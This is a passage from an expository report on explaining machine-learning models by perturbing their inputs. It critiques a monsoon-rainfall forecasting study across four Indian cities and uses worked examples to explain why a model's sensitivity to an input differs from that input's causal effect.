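This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that trained networks often behave like the third model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether the scores could identify the direction of an input's effect and whether the prediction was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular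 data, but no method did well on images.

The correct answers came from perturbing one input through 20 values within 10% of its range on either side, holding the others fixed, and running the network each time. The theorem doesn't apply to such direct queries, because the responses don't have to sum to any particular total and don't depend on a distant baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many queries are enough. Suppose the prediction can't change faster than L per unit of input, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε when the input moves by up to δ. Testing n random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and finds a sensitive model with probability

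1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92%. If ten inputs may change together, reaching 90% takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A few direct queries are therefore reliable for one input, but a thorough search for interactions soon requires a very large number of runs.

Changing one input at a time also can't produce a stable ranking of inputs if the data don't determine one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ordering every pair of inputs). If two equally good networks rely on different inputs from a collinear pair, any ranking that orders the pair the same way for both networks must be wrong about at least one of them. A response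 norm reflects the particular network being tested, so its ranking can change with retraining.

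## What did a study of rainfall forecasts in four Indian cities show?

Ghosh and colleagues trained a separate network for each of four cities to forecast the next day's monsoon rain. They then lowered the inputs one at a time and measured how far the forecasts moved. Bengaluru's network responded most to wind, Mumbai's and Delhi's to earlier rain, and Kolkata's about equally to several variables. Later work by the same researchers supports much of this pattern. The sizes of the responses are harder to interpret because the paper leaves out several details of the calculation.

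### The data and the network

The data cover June to September of every year from 1998 to 2020. They come from a reanalysis, which combines past observations with a weather model to estimate the weather in every cell of a grid. Ghosh and colleagues probably used IMDAA, an Indian reanalysis with a grid spacing of 0.12°, although they name ERA5, a global reanalysis, and give a spacing of 0.25°.

The four researchers cite the article that introduced IMDAA as their reference for the data. They also name IMDAA as their source in a 2026 follow-up, *Benchmarking ConvLSTM for One-Day-Ahead IMDAA Rainfall-Field Prediction across Four Indian Cities*, which has the same number of grid cells in each city: 42 in Bengaluru, 36 in Delhi, 15 in Mumbai and 9 in Kolkata. The area these cells cover also suggests IMDAA. The 2025 study took cells up to 10 km beyond each city's boundary, and Bengaluru's block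 of 7 by 6 cells measures about 90 by 80 km at IMDAA's 0.12° spacing but 190 by 160 km at ERA5's 0.25°. The study also used relative humidity near the ground, which NCMRWF, the Indian forecasting centre that distributes IMDAA, lists as one of the dataset's variables. ERA5's surface data give the dew point instead, and users have to calculate the humidity from it.

Each sample covers seven days. For every day, the network receives maps of 11 weather variables (13 in Mumbai), plus copies of those variables and of rainfall from one, two and three days earlier. Convolutional layers use blocks of 3 by 3 cells to pick out local patterns in each day's maps. A ConvLSTM layer, which also works on maps, then carries information from one day to the next. The network then averages its features over the map and uses them to predict the next day's average rainfall over the city.

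An automated search set the size of each network, from 32 convolutional filters in Bengaluru to 128 in Kolkata. It chose 3 by 3 blocks over 5 by 5 blocks in every city, and Ghosh and colleagues infer from this that the forecasts depend mainly on close neighbours. This inference seems doubtful, since Kolkata's whole grid is only 3 by 3.

They trained on the first 70% of the record, used the next 15% for validation and tested on the last 15%. In training, they gave more weight to errors on the wettest tenth of days. They applied robust scaling to every input and transformed rainfall y to log(1 + y).

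### Are the errors really in millimetres per day?

The follow-up's errors are far larger than the original study's, though they should be similar because both studies forecast the rain averaged over each city for nearly the same test years. The table compares the root-mean-square error of the 2025 networks with the lowest error that any of ten methods reached in 2026.

| City | 2025 error (mm/day) | Lowest 2026 error (mm/day) | Ratio |
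|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | 0.21 | 5.98 | 29 |
| Mumbai | 0.52 | 14.27 | 28 |
| Delhi | 0.48 | 14.54 | 30 |
| Kolkata | 1.80 | 9.28 | 5 |

A mistake in the units is more likely than the older networks being almost thirty times as accurate in three cities. In the follow-up, the researchers average four records a day to get a mean *hourly* rate and then multiply by 24. If they skipped that multiplication in 2025, the errors labelled "mm/day" are actually in millimetres per hour, which would explain a ratio of 24. Calculating the errors from log(1 + y) without converting back to rainfall would shrink them further.

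Neither mistake explains the Kolkata result, so something else may have gone wrong there. An error of 1.80 mm per hour would be 43 mm a day. The Kolkata network's error was also lower on extreme days (1.31) than overall, whereas in the other three cities it was higher on extreme days.

In the 2026 tests, a forecast for Delhi based only on the time of year had an error of about 16 mm a day, so an error of 0.48 mm would mean an almost perfect forecast. A network that good should depend heavily on the latest weather, but when Ghosh and colleagues hid the entire latest day from the Delhi network, its error hardly changed. In the follow-up, hiding that day raised the error by 1.3 mm in one Delhi network and 2.1 mm in another.

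This is an inference from two sets of published figures, and the researchers haven't confirmed it. If it is right, the response norms below may not be in millimetres per day either. Comparisons within the 2025 study are still valid as long as its norms and errors are in the same unit.

### The rankings

The study ranks the inputs by response norm and by permutation importance. The inputs include convective rain, which comes from storms too small for the weather model's grid, and large-scale rain, which comes from the broader cloud systems that the grid can represent.

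| City | Largest response norms (mm) | Largest rises in error after shuffling (mm/day) |
|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | East–west and north–south wind, 0.040–0.045; wind speed, 0.03 | Wind speed, 0.005–0.006; the two wind components, 0.004–0.005 |
| Mumbai | Convective rain, 0.20–0.22 | Convective rain, 0.007–0.008; cloud cover, 0.006–0.007 |
| Delhi | Convective rain two days earlier, 0.45; current convective and large-scale rain, 0.35–0.40 | Most inputs between −0.008 and 0 |
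| Kolkata | Sea-level pressure, evaporation, humidity, one wind component and large-scale rain, 0.07–0.09 | Evaporation, 0.005–0.006; skin temperature, 0.004–0.005 |

The two methods' rankings are most similar in Bengaluru, where the three wind variables top both lists. In Mumbai, convective rain ranks first by both methods, but the rankings below it differ. Cloud cover is second by shuffling but near the middle by response norm, while evaporation and humidity rank higher by response norm than by shuffling.

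The contrast between response norms and shuffling results is sharpest in Delhi. Its norms are the largest of the four cities, but shuffling most inputs left the error unchanged or slightly lower. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the inputs can substitute for one another, which is plausible because the network receives several copies of most values.

The follow-up gives some independent support, although it comes from the same researchers and covers the same cities. They shuffled whole groups of variables in newly trained networks. Wind again came first in Bengaluru, and past rainfall came first in Mumbai and Delhi. In Kolkata the leading group depended on the type of network, which fits the lack of a clear leader there in 2025. The wind group has an advantage because it contains three variables, while the other groups have one each.

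They also trained networks with and without past rainfall to test whether the variable is useful, not just whether it affects a trained network's output. In Mumbai, adding past rainfall cut the error by 1.1 to 1.5 mm a day in all three types of network. In Delhi, it cut the error by about 0.3 mm in two types but made no real difference to the ConvLSTM, the type used in 2025. Yet shuffling past rainfall in a trained Delhi ConvLSTM raised its error by 0.53 mm, so that network relied on past rainfall even though a ConvLSTM trained without it did just as well.

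### What the paper leaves out

Ghosh and colleagues describe the test in one sentence and call the result an L2 norm. Someone who wanted to repeat it would also need to know:

- how large the reduction was, and whether they subtracted an amount or multiplied by a factor
- whether they reduced the original values or the scaled ones
- whether the reduction covered every grid cell and all seven days
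- which samples they used, and whether they summed or averaged the squared responses
- whether they converted the forecasts back from log(1 + y) before subtracting them.

The grid size is also unclear. One passage describes 64 grid points per city, but the table of data points lists between 9 and 42. If the researchers padded every grid to 8 by 8, Kolkata's nine real cells would make up only about a seventh of the map, and averaging over the map could dilute their effect.

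Some of these gaps could affect the ranking of the variables. If the code multiplied robustly scaled values by 0.9, the scaling trap described earlier, the size of each change would depend on the value's distance from the median. Rain is very uneven, so a storm can lie ten interquartile ranges above the median and would be cut by a whole interquartile range. Pressure is seldom more than about two interquartile ranges from its median, so its change would rarely exceed 0.2 interquartile ranges. The rain variables would change much more on the stormiest days, and an L2 norm gives those days the most weight. Convective rain could then rank first in Mumbai and Delhi partly because of its distribution.

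The study also gives no measure of uncertainty. Its results appear to describe one network per city, with no repeats from other random starting weights. This matters most in Kolkata, where the leading norms are so close that retraining the network could easily change their order. The follow-up trained every neural network five times, but its explanations also used only one of the five.

### Is Delhi's 0.45 mm a sum or an average?

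The paper's "L2 norm" could be the square root of the *summed* squares or, if the researchers used the name loosely, the RMS response. The published numbers for Delhi allow a rough check of which one it is.

The record has 23 seasons of 122 days, or 2,806 days, and 15% of that is about 420. If 0.45 mm is a sum over those days, the RMS response is

0.45 / √420 ≈ 0.022 mm

This is less than a twentieth of the network's error of 0.48 mm. If 0.45 mm is already the RMS response, a slight reduction in one input moves the forecast by almost as much as the network is typically wrong. When such a movement is unrelated to the existing error, their squares add, and the new error would be

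√(0.48² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.66 mm

That is a rise of 0.18 mm. Shuffling most of the Delhi inputs changed the error by at most about 0.008 mm, even though shuffling normally changes an input far more than a slight reduction does. Convective rain from two days earlier isn't among the three inputs that Ghosh and colleagues single out as raising the error. With an RMS response of 0.022 mm, the same formula gives a rise of only 0.0005 mm, which fits the shuffling results much better.

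The movement may not be unrelated to the error, though, and could even reduce it. A second calculation avoids this assumption:

1. Shuffling changes an input by an RMS of 1.41 standard deviations. This is 14 times as much as a reduction of a tenth of a standard deviation.
2. If the network responds roughly in proportion, and the reduction moved the forecasts by an RMS of 0.45 mm, shuffling would move them by about 6.4 mm.
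3. Any movement larger than twice the original error, or 0.97 mm, must raise the error, however the two are related.

If 0.45 mm is an average, shuffling would therefore have raised the error by several millimetres, and it didn't. If 0.45 mm is a sum, shuffling would change the forecasts by only about 0.3 mm, so the error could stay the same. The average could still be the right reading if the "slight" reduction was at least two-thirds of a standard deviation, or if the network's response levels off for larger changes.

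So 0.45 mm is more likely a sum. This conclusion relies on a value read from a chart and assumes that the norm covers the whole test set and has the same unit as the error. The exact number of days makes little difference. With 700 days, the RMS response would be 0.017 mm instead of 0.022 mm.

The simple version of the check can't decide the question for Bengaluru or Kolkata, where even the averaged reading would raise the error by less than 0.005 mm. But the researchers presumably used one formula for all four cities. If every norm is a sum over about 420 days, the leading RMS responses are small everywhere:

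| City | Leading RMS response (mm) | Share of the network's error |
|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | 0.002 | 1% |
| Mumbai | 0.010 | 2% |
| Delhi | 0.022 | 5% |
| Kolkata | 0.004 | 0.2% |

Without knowing the size of the reduction, readers can't tell whether a small response means that these networks are insensitive to their inputs or that the researchers barely changed those inputs.

### Inputs that depend on one another

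Many of the inputs can't change independently, because they are calculated from one another or repeat the same value. Lowering only one of them produces a combination unlike the training data, and sometimes an impossible one.

Rainfall is the clearest example. ECMWF, the European centre that produces ERA5, defines total precipitation as the sum of convective and large-scale precipitation, and Google's catalogue entry for ERA5 gives the same rule for the hourly rates. IMDAA has the same three variables, so the rule should hold there too, at least where it doesn't snow. The networks receive all three for earlier days. Suppose yesterday's rainfall was 10 mm, with 6 mm convective and 4 mm large-scale. If only the convective input is cut by 10%, the two parts add up to 9.4 mm, but the total given to the network is still 10 mm.

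There are two ways to repair this. Lowering the total to 9.4 mm tests the model's response to less rain, while raising the large-scale part to 4.6 mm tests its response to the same amount of rain from a different source.

The division into convective and large-scale rain is also partly a product of the weather model, because it depends on the model's grid cell size. According to ECMWF, ERA5's grid spacing is 31 km, compared with 12 km for IMDAA, so the two could divide the same storm differently. Mumbai's top-ranked variable might therefore get a different score with another reanalysis, even for the same rain.

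The rain differences are tied just as tightly. Ghosh and colleagues calculate each one by subtracting a day's rain from the previous day's:

ΔP_lag = P_(t−lag) − P_(t−(lag−1))

If 10 mm fell two days ago and 6 mm fell yesterday, the difference is 4 mm. Lowering the older value to 9 mm should reduce the difference to 3 mm, but the network still receives 4. The sign is also easy to misread, because a positive difference means the rain is easing off. Reducing this input therefore describes rain that eases off more slowly or even picks up.

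The lagged copies described earlier matter most for Delhi. Its highest-ranked input, convective rain two days earlier, contains only values that also appear elsewhere in the sample. The response of 0.45 mm may therefore partly reflect how the network handles two different amounts of convective rain for the same day.

The lagged copies also affect the study's test of memory, in which the researchers hid one day at a time. Hiding an earlier day removes little, because the lagged channels of later days still contain its weather. The latest day's weather isn't copied anywhere else, so that day tends to look the most important even if the network uses every day equally. In the 2025 study, the latest day ranked first in Bengaluru, Mumbai and Kolkata, but the day before ranked higher in Delhi. The follow-up dropped the lagged copies, and the latest day then ranked first in all four cities. The networks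 therefore do seem to emphasize recent weather, and Delhi does not seem to be a real exception.

Wind speed is linked to the two wind components less strictly, because the study uses daily averages. A wind that blows at 5 m/s from the west for half the day and from the east for the other half has an average speed of 5 m/s, but its east–west component averages zero. The average speed can be higher than the speed calculated from the average components, but never lower. For a steady wind with components of 3 and 4 m/s, both speeds are 5 m/s. Lowering only the average speed to 4.5 m/s gives values that no wind could have. Lowering only one component gives possible values, but for a wind that changes direction during the day. Wind speed and the two components are the three leading variables for Bengaluru.

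For most cities, the inputs include pressure twice, once at the surface and once adjusted to sea level. The two values are almost equal in low-lying Kolkata, so lowering only one creates a gap that hardly ever occurs in the training data. Evaporation scores highly in Kolkata, but the study doesn't give the sign convention of its own data. In ERA5, negative values mean evaporation, so subtracting from the value means more evaporation, while multiplying it by 0.9 means less.

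The follow-up removes most of these links. It leaves out convective and large-scale rain on the grounds that they are too close to the quantity being forecast, uses no lagged copies or rain differences, and shuffles the three wind variables together. Its inputs would be a good starting point for anyone repeating the 2025 perturbation test.

### What the researchers claim

Ghosh and colleagues call the test a "causal sensitivity analysis" in their methods section, but in the conclusion they say that the patterns agree with earlier observations "without claiming causation". The conclusion describes the experiment better, because the test changes only an input to the model, not the weather.

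Other phrases are similarly imprecise. The paper warns that its maps of where the networks focus aren't proof of physical mechanisms, but it also speaks of identifying "dominant meteorological drivers". The abstract gives "prediction horizons" of one day for Bengaluru and five for Kolkata, but these are the number of days back that the useful inputs go. Every network forecasts exactly one day ahead.

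To show that the rankings are physically plausible, the researchers compare them with earlier studies of each city's rainfall. These comparisons are weak evidence, because it is hard to think of a ranking that would have failed them. For Mumbai, the researchers cite work that links extreme rain to large-scale wind patterns and urban effects. Wind played only a minor role in their network there, yet they call the network's behaviour consistent with what is known because it relies on rain and focuses on the coast. For Delhi, no variable dominated, and they say this fits rain that has many regional causes.

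Based on these results, they also advise forecasters to check the quality of the highest-ranked variables most carefully, and cities to add weather stations in the areas where the networks focus. The advice on data quality is reasonable for someone who runs these particular networks, since an error in a sensitive input shifts the forecast. But the study provides no evidence that new measurements where the networks focus would improve forecasts, which it would need to justify adding stations. By 2026 the researchers were more cautious, writing that such maps do not identify "monitoring priorities".

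## Can a model's sensitivity be read as a cause in the world?

Suppose lowering humidity by 0.1 lowers a network's rainfall forecast by 0.6 mm. People draw three different conclusions from a result like this:

- Lowering the humidity value lowers this network's forecast.
- Drier air would bring less rain.
- The network computes its forecast in a certain way, for instance by combining humidity and wind in one hidden unit.

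This test supports only the conclusion about the forecast. The analyst changed one input, held the others fixed and saw the output change, which is enough to show that the input affects the network's output. It doesn't show what the atmosphere would do, or what happens inside the network between the input and the output.

Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, separates "explaining a machine" from "explaining the real world" and shows why the machine is easier to explain. A causal claim normally requires that nothing unmeasured affects both the variable we change and the outcome. This holds when the outcome is the model's output, because the inputs alone determine it. It may not hold for a real-world outcome such as rain, which has causes that no data set records.

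*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists causal misreadings from published applied papers, such as the claim that one input matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Such a claim needs a separate causal model.

### The same function by different routes

These two networks have two hidden units each, a and b:

Network A: a = x_1, b = x_2, f = a + b

Network B: a = 2x_1 + x_2, b = x_1, f = a − b

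Networks A and B both return x_1 + x_2 for every input, so an analyst cannot tell them apart by changing the inputs. Lowering x_1 by 0.1 always lowers the output by 0.1. In network A the change passes through one unit, while in network B it lowers a by 0.2 and b by 0.1, and the change in b cancels half the effect of the change in a. An analyst can tell the networks apart by forcing b to zero, because network A then returns only x_1, while network B returns a, which is 2x_1 + x_2.

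Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom of this kind exists in linear networks with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies the input by a matrix W_1 and the result by a matrix W_2. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W_1 with QW_1 and W_2 with W_2Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity but not the network's output, because the two Qs cancel. To illustrate this, they chose weights that made the hidden activity trace an elephant while the network still solved its task. Requiring the network to withstand noise in its inputs did not remove this freedom, but requiring it to withstand noise in its weights did.

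Looking inside a network doesn't always settle the matter either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible subnetwork and found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. On average, each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways. They also tested two candidate algorithms by altering the network's internal values, and both matched perfectly.

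These were toy networks, and training them on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues also grant that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour. How the network computes its output internally hardly matters for ranking weather inputs, but it matters more to someone who plans to edit the network.

### Perfect predictors with misleading sensitivities

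Better training doesn't remove the difference between a model's sensitivity to an input and that input's effect in the world. In each of the following examples, the model is the best possible predictor from its inputs.

**A hidden cause.** Let U be the moisture in a column of air, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the rainfall Y equal U on a suitable scale. Nobody measures U directly. Two instruments give the readings

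X_1 = U + noise, X_2 = U + noise

where the two noises are independent and have variance 1. By symmetry, the best linear predictor has the form w(X_1 + X_2). Its error must be uncorrelated with each reading, or we could improve it. The covariance of X_1 with Y is 1, its variance is 2 and its covariance with X_2 is 1, so

1 − 2w − w = 0, which gives w = 1/3

The forecast is therefore (X_1 + X_2)/3. Lowering the first reading by 0.3 lowers the forecast by 0.1. But neither reading causes Y, so tampering with an instrument doesn't change the rain.

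The sensitivity here measures how informative a reading is. If a better first instrument reduces the noise variance of X_1 to 0.25, the best forecast becomes (4X_1 + X_2)/6. The sensitivity to the first reading doubles to 2/3 and the sensitivity to the second halves to 1/6, although neither reading has any effect on the rain. With the original instruments, letting the second reading change with the first, as in a joint perturbation, moves the response further from the true effect of zero, from 1/3 to 1/2 per unit.

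**A chain.** Now suppose that humidity X_1 affects cloud X_2, which affects rain Y:

X_2 = 0.5X_1 + E_2

Y = 2X_2 + E_3

E_2 and E_3 are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. The best forecast of rain from humidity and cloud is 2X_2, so its sensitivity to humidity is zero. Yet raising humidity by 1 raises cloud by 0.5 and rain by 1, so the total effect of humidity on rain is 1. Its direct effect, with cloud held fixed, is 0.

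If we remove cloud from the inputs and retrain, the best forecast is X_1, and its sensitivity to X_1 is 1, which equals the total effect. This model forecasts much worse, with an error variance of 5 instead of 1. Choosing inputs to minimise the error can therefore move a model's sensitivities further from the total effects.

*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, meaning the effects of changing one variable while the others keep the values they had before the change. The paper's "total dependence plot" lets those variables change in response, but the analyst must supply a causal model of how they do so. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) similarly separates an input's direct share of Integrated Gradients from the change passed on through other inputs.

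An input's total and direct effects can differ greatly in real data. In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie (2019) analysed the fuel economy of 398 car models from 1970 to 1982. Japanese cars went much further on a gallon than American ones, but the average American engine was more than twice as large. With engine size and the other inputs held fixed, the Japanese advantage was slight. A buyer choosing between typical cars needs the total difference, while the small direct difference is better evidence about the manufacturers' technology.

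**A common effect.** Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Blood glucose G depends on the carbohydrate C in the breakfast, in grams, and on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0):

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated. Bayes' rule gives the log odds of diabetes from the two inputs:

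log odds = 0.4(G − 85 − 0.4C) − 9.73

For a patient with a glucose reading of 125 who ate 60 g of carbohydrate, the model's predicted probability of diabetes is about 3%. If we lower the carbohydrate input to 40 g and hold glucose fixed, the probability rises to 47%. This increase is correct even though eating less carbohydrate doesn't cause diabetes, because a small breakfast doesn't account for so high a reading and diabetes becomes a more likely explanation.

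The false sensitivity arises because glucose is a common effect, or collider, of the other two variables. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes. A smaller breakfast would have lowered the glucose by 0.4 × 20 = 8, to 117. When both inputs are changed, the model again gives 3%.

Martin and Haufe remove the problem by treating the context as an intervention. They ask what we could learn about diabetes from carbohydrate if someone had *set* the glucose to 125. Setting glucose cuts its link to both of its causes, so carbohydrate scores zero. The calculation requires the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects.

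A model can also be sensitive to an input that is an effect of the quantity it predicts. In an example from Zhao and Hastie, hours of study determine a student's grade, and a teacher fits a model that estimates the hours from the grade. Raising the grade raises the estimate, but giving the student extra marks doesn't change how long they studied.

| Example | Input changed | Model's sensitivity | Real total effect |
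|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | One reading | 1/3 | 0 |
| Chain | Humidity | 0 | 1 |
| Common effect | Carbohydrate | −0.16 in log odds per gram | 0 |

### When a sensitivity does equal an effect

Zhao and Hastie start from a coincidence. To draw a partial dependence plot, the analyst sets x_j to a value v in every sample and averages the predictions:

average of f(v, other inputs)

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, gives this formula for the average outcome if someone set x_j to v in the world:

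E[Y | do(x_j = v)] = average of E[Y | x_j = v, other inputs]

The word "do" means that x_j is set to v by intervention, not just observed to equal v. Training a network on squared error pushes its output toward the expected outcome given the inputs, so if training succeeds, the two formulas are the same. This argument also applies to small changes, so under the right conditions, the signed mean response to a perturbation h is the average effect on Y of shifting the real x_j by h. A response norm measures the size of these effects but not their direction.

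The conditions are demanding:

- None of the other inputs is an effect of x_j, even indirectly.
- The other inputs block every back-door path between x_j and Y.
- The data include enough cases near each altered input.
- The model is accurate there.
- The change corresponds to a definite action in the world.

A back-door path is a route through the graph that begins with an arrow *into* x_j. In the hidden-cause example, X_1 ← U → Y is a back-door path. Including U as an input would block it, but nobody measured U. In the chain and the breakfast example, another input is an effect of the one we change. Adding more inputs is not always safer, because a path that contains a collider is already blocked, and including the collider opens it.

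The last condition is easy to overlook in weather. Air can become drier because it warms, because it sinks or because the wind brings in drier air. "Humidity falls by 5%" could describe any of these, although they would affect rain differently.

A ranking of sensitivities is harder to read causally than a single sensitivity, because the conditions apply to each variable separately. If humidity affects cloud and both are inputs, the sensitivity to cloud may be a total effect, while the sensitivity to humidity can only be a direct effect, so ranking them together compares two different quantities. This problem arises repeatedly in Ghosh and colleagues' rainfall networks, because their inputs include humidity, cloud, evaporation and earlier rain.

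Zhao and Hastie carefully attempt a causal reading, using house prices and air pollution in 506 districts around Boston. They assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other inputs, which seems reasonable for inputs such as the number of rooms. Their plots for three kinds of model show the predicted price barely changing until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, then dropping. They don't call the drop causal, because an unmeasured common cause might explain it. They admit that their assumptions about the causal graph rest on their own judgement, and say that such plots should not replace a randomised experiment.

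*Peer Relationships Are a Direct Cause of the Adolescent Mental Health Crisis* is much bolder. The researchers used a model fitted to cohort data, changed the participants' starting values for peer problems, screen time and physical inactivity, left the other predictors unchanged and interpreted the new predictions as causal effects. They concede in the method section that making sure every back-door path is closed is "hardly possible in practice", but the title states the causal claim without qualification. Measuring the predictors before the outcome helps against reversed causation but doesn't rule out a hidden cause of both.

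Even a correct estimate may hold only while current practices continue. Zhao and Hastie cite a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. Hospitals were sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the better care explained their lower death rate. A hospital that used the prediction to treat them as low-risk would have removed the care that protected them.

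Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, need less than a full causal graph. They switch a yes-or-no input from 0 to 1, hold the other inputs fixed and average the change in the prediction. They assume that every variable is observed, that no input is an effect of the outcome, that the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities exactly, and that variables are independent only where the graph requires it. Under these assumptions, they prove that the average change is nonzero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome.

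The theorem is slightly too strong, because signed effects can cancel. Even when all the stated assumptions hold, an input can raise the probability of the outcome by 0.2 in half the population and lower it by 0.2 in the other half. That input is a direct cause with an average effect of zero, though a response norm would detect it. Under these assumptions, an analyst can still find the direct causes without knowing how the inputs affect one another.

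Hidden variables weaken the result considerably, because Cheng and colleagues then accept an observed proxy as a suitable substitute for a hidden direct cause. They warn in their introduction that ice-cream sales predict drownings without causing them. In a model that lacks temperature, ice-cream sales could pass as a proxy for heat. Such a proxy may be good enough for judging whether a model relies on sensible information, but banning ice cream would not prevent drownings.

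### A forward pass and Pearl's counterfactual

Rerunning a network on an altered input takes one forward pass, meaning one calculation from input to output. Pearl's counterfactual asks what would have happened to this particular case if one thing had been different, and it takes three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the case's own noise terms.
2. Action: set the chosen variable to its new value.
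3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream with the same noise.

On one day in the humidity chain, X_1 = 8, X_2 = 5 and Y = 11. The cloud equation gives E_2 = 5 − 4 = 1, and the rain equation gives E_3 = 11 − 10 = 1. If we set the humidity to 6, cloud becomes 3 + 1 = 4 and rain becomes 8 + 1 = 9, so the day would have had 2 units less rain.

The best forecasting model, f = 2X_2, forecasts 10 for this day. Lowering only its humidity input leaves the forecast at 10. If we also lower its cloud input to the counterfactual value, the forecast falls to 8. The drop of 2 is correct, but the true counterfactual is 9. The forecast is 1 too low because it leaves out the noise that made this day rainier than expected, which abduction recovers from the observed rain.

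To answer a counterfactual question about the world, an analyst needs the causal model's equations as well as its arrows, and nobody can repeat the events to check the answer. The counterfactual perturbations in this report need neither the equations nor the arrows, because they only recompute the network.

Sometimes the variable of interest isn't an input. A network that reads chest X-rays receives only pixels, so the patient's age can't be changed directly. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) use Pearl's steps to change it indirectly. An image generator infers what is particular to the patient, changes the age or sex and redraws the X-ray, which the classifier then reads. They made 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90.

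To test the idea, Ibrahim and colleagues built classifiers with increasing amounts of deliberate bias and checked whether each increase raised the measured error. Averaged over three repetitions, the ordinary error rose in 6.3 of the nine steps, and the error averaged over the altered images rose in 8.7. This is encouraging, but all the results depend on the generator. If it makes lungs look sicker whenever it makes a patient look older, a sound classifier will seem biased. The researchers say their measures should accompany checks of the generator and tests on outside data.

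### Is changing an input already a causal intervention?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum would say yes, because they regard an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output (*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, 2019). To make this precise, they represent each feature with two variables. One is the true property of the object, such as the actual humidity, and the other is the number entered into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an analyst can set the entered number to any value without changing the true property.

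This makes the calculation easy. If T is the set of inputs we fix, then

E[output | do(x_T)] = average of f(x_T, other inputs)

where the other inputs keep their usual joint distribution. No assumptions about how humidity and cloud affect each other are necessary, because changing an entered number doesn't alter the other entries.

Their argument seems right, and it doesn't contradict the examples above, because Janzing and colleagues exclude causal relations outside the computer, where the thing being predicted may itself cause the features. Ghosh and colleagues could defend the phrase "causal sensitivity analysis" by using "causal" in the same sense, but most readers of a paper about rainfall would still read it as a claim about rain itself.

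For some models, the output is itself the outcome of interest. If a bank lends to anyone whose score passes a threshold, correcting the income on an application can change the bank's decision. Earning more might change the score by a different amount, because a higher income also affects savings and debts, which the bank considers too. The model's response to income alone is therefore enough for an applicant correcting a typing error, but one considering a new job needs a causal model of household finances.

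Zhao takes a stricter view in his talk, concluding that explanations of black-box machines are "really meaningful only when they are causal", and that they must include the relations among the inputs. He tells of a small boy who notices that the television weatherman is always right and wonders whether he is the Monkey King, a hero of Chinese legend who can arrange for rain. In fact, the weatherman reads out a weather model's forecast. If a predictor of rain takes both the model's forecast and the weatherman's as inputs, the two are always equal, so neither partial dependence nor accumulated local effects can show which deserves the credit.

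The story shows that credit depends on how the inputs came about. But "only" is too strong, because it is worth knowing how a faulty humidity sensor affects a forecast, and finding this out doesn't require a causal model of the weather.

### Building the causal graph into the score

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, propose a measure of how much each cause contributes to an outcome. They borrow the idea from studies of twins. If a person could be given new genes but exactly the same environment, a trait such as height might change. The larger the change on average, the more the genes explain.

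To apply this to any set of variables, the analyst draws the causal graph and writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own independent noise. The outcome is then a function of all the noises, Y = f(E). The score for a variable comes from redrawing its noise, keeping all the others and letting the change flow through the graph:

ξ = Var[f(E) − f(E with that variable's noise redrawn)] / (2 × Var[f(E)])

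If the inputs don't affect one another and have no common causes, each input's noise is its value, and ξ is the total Sobol index. Otherwise, ξ includes the variation a variable adds, along with the effects of that variation through other variables, but excludes variation that comes from the variable's own causes.

In the humidity chain, let X_1 also have a variance of 1. Substituting the equations gives Y = X_1 + 2E_2 + E_3, whose variance is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. Humidity therefore explains 1/6 of the variation, although the best forecaster does not use it. Cloud's own noise explains 4/6, and the rain's own noise explains the remaining 1/6. The weatherman's share is zero because he adds no variation of his own to the forecast he reads.

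The causal graph matters as much as the data. Gao and Zhao illustrate this with two variables that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and an outcome Y = W_1 × W_2. In all three rows below, W_1 and W_2 are statistically independent and the data look identical.

| Causal story | Score of W_1 | Score of W_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | 1 | 1 |
| W_1 affects W_2 (W_2 = W_1 × E_2) | 0 | 1 |
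| W_2 affects W_1 (W_1 = W_2 × E_1) | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, flipping W_1 also flips W_2, so their product stays the same. A perturbation test that flips W_1 alone changes the output by 2 every time, whichever row applies. The analyst could not work out which row applies from any number of such tests or any amount of this kind of data.

Knowing the graph is still not quite enough to determine the score, because the score compares the same individual in two situations and the data contain only one of them. Gao and Zhao get a single value by assuming comonotonicity, which roughly means that a person who would rank high in one situation would rank equally high in the other. Without this or a similar assumption, the data usually give only a range of possible values.

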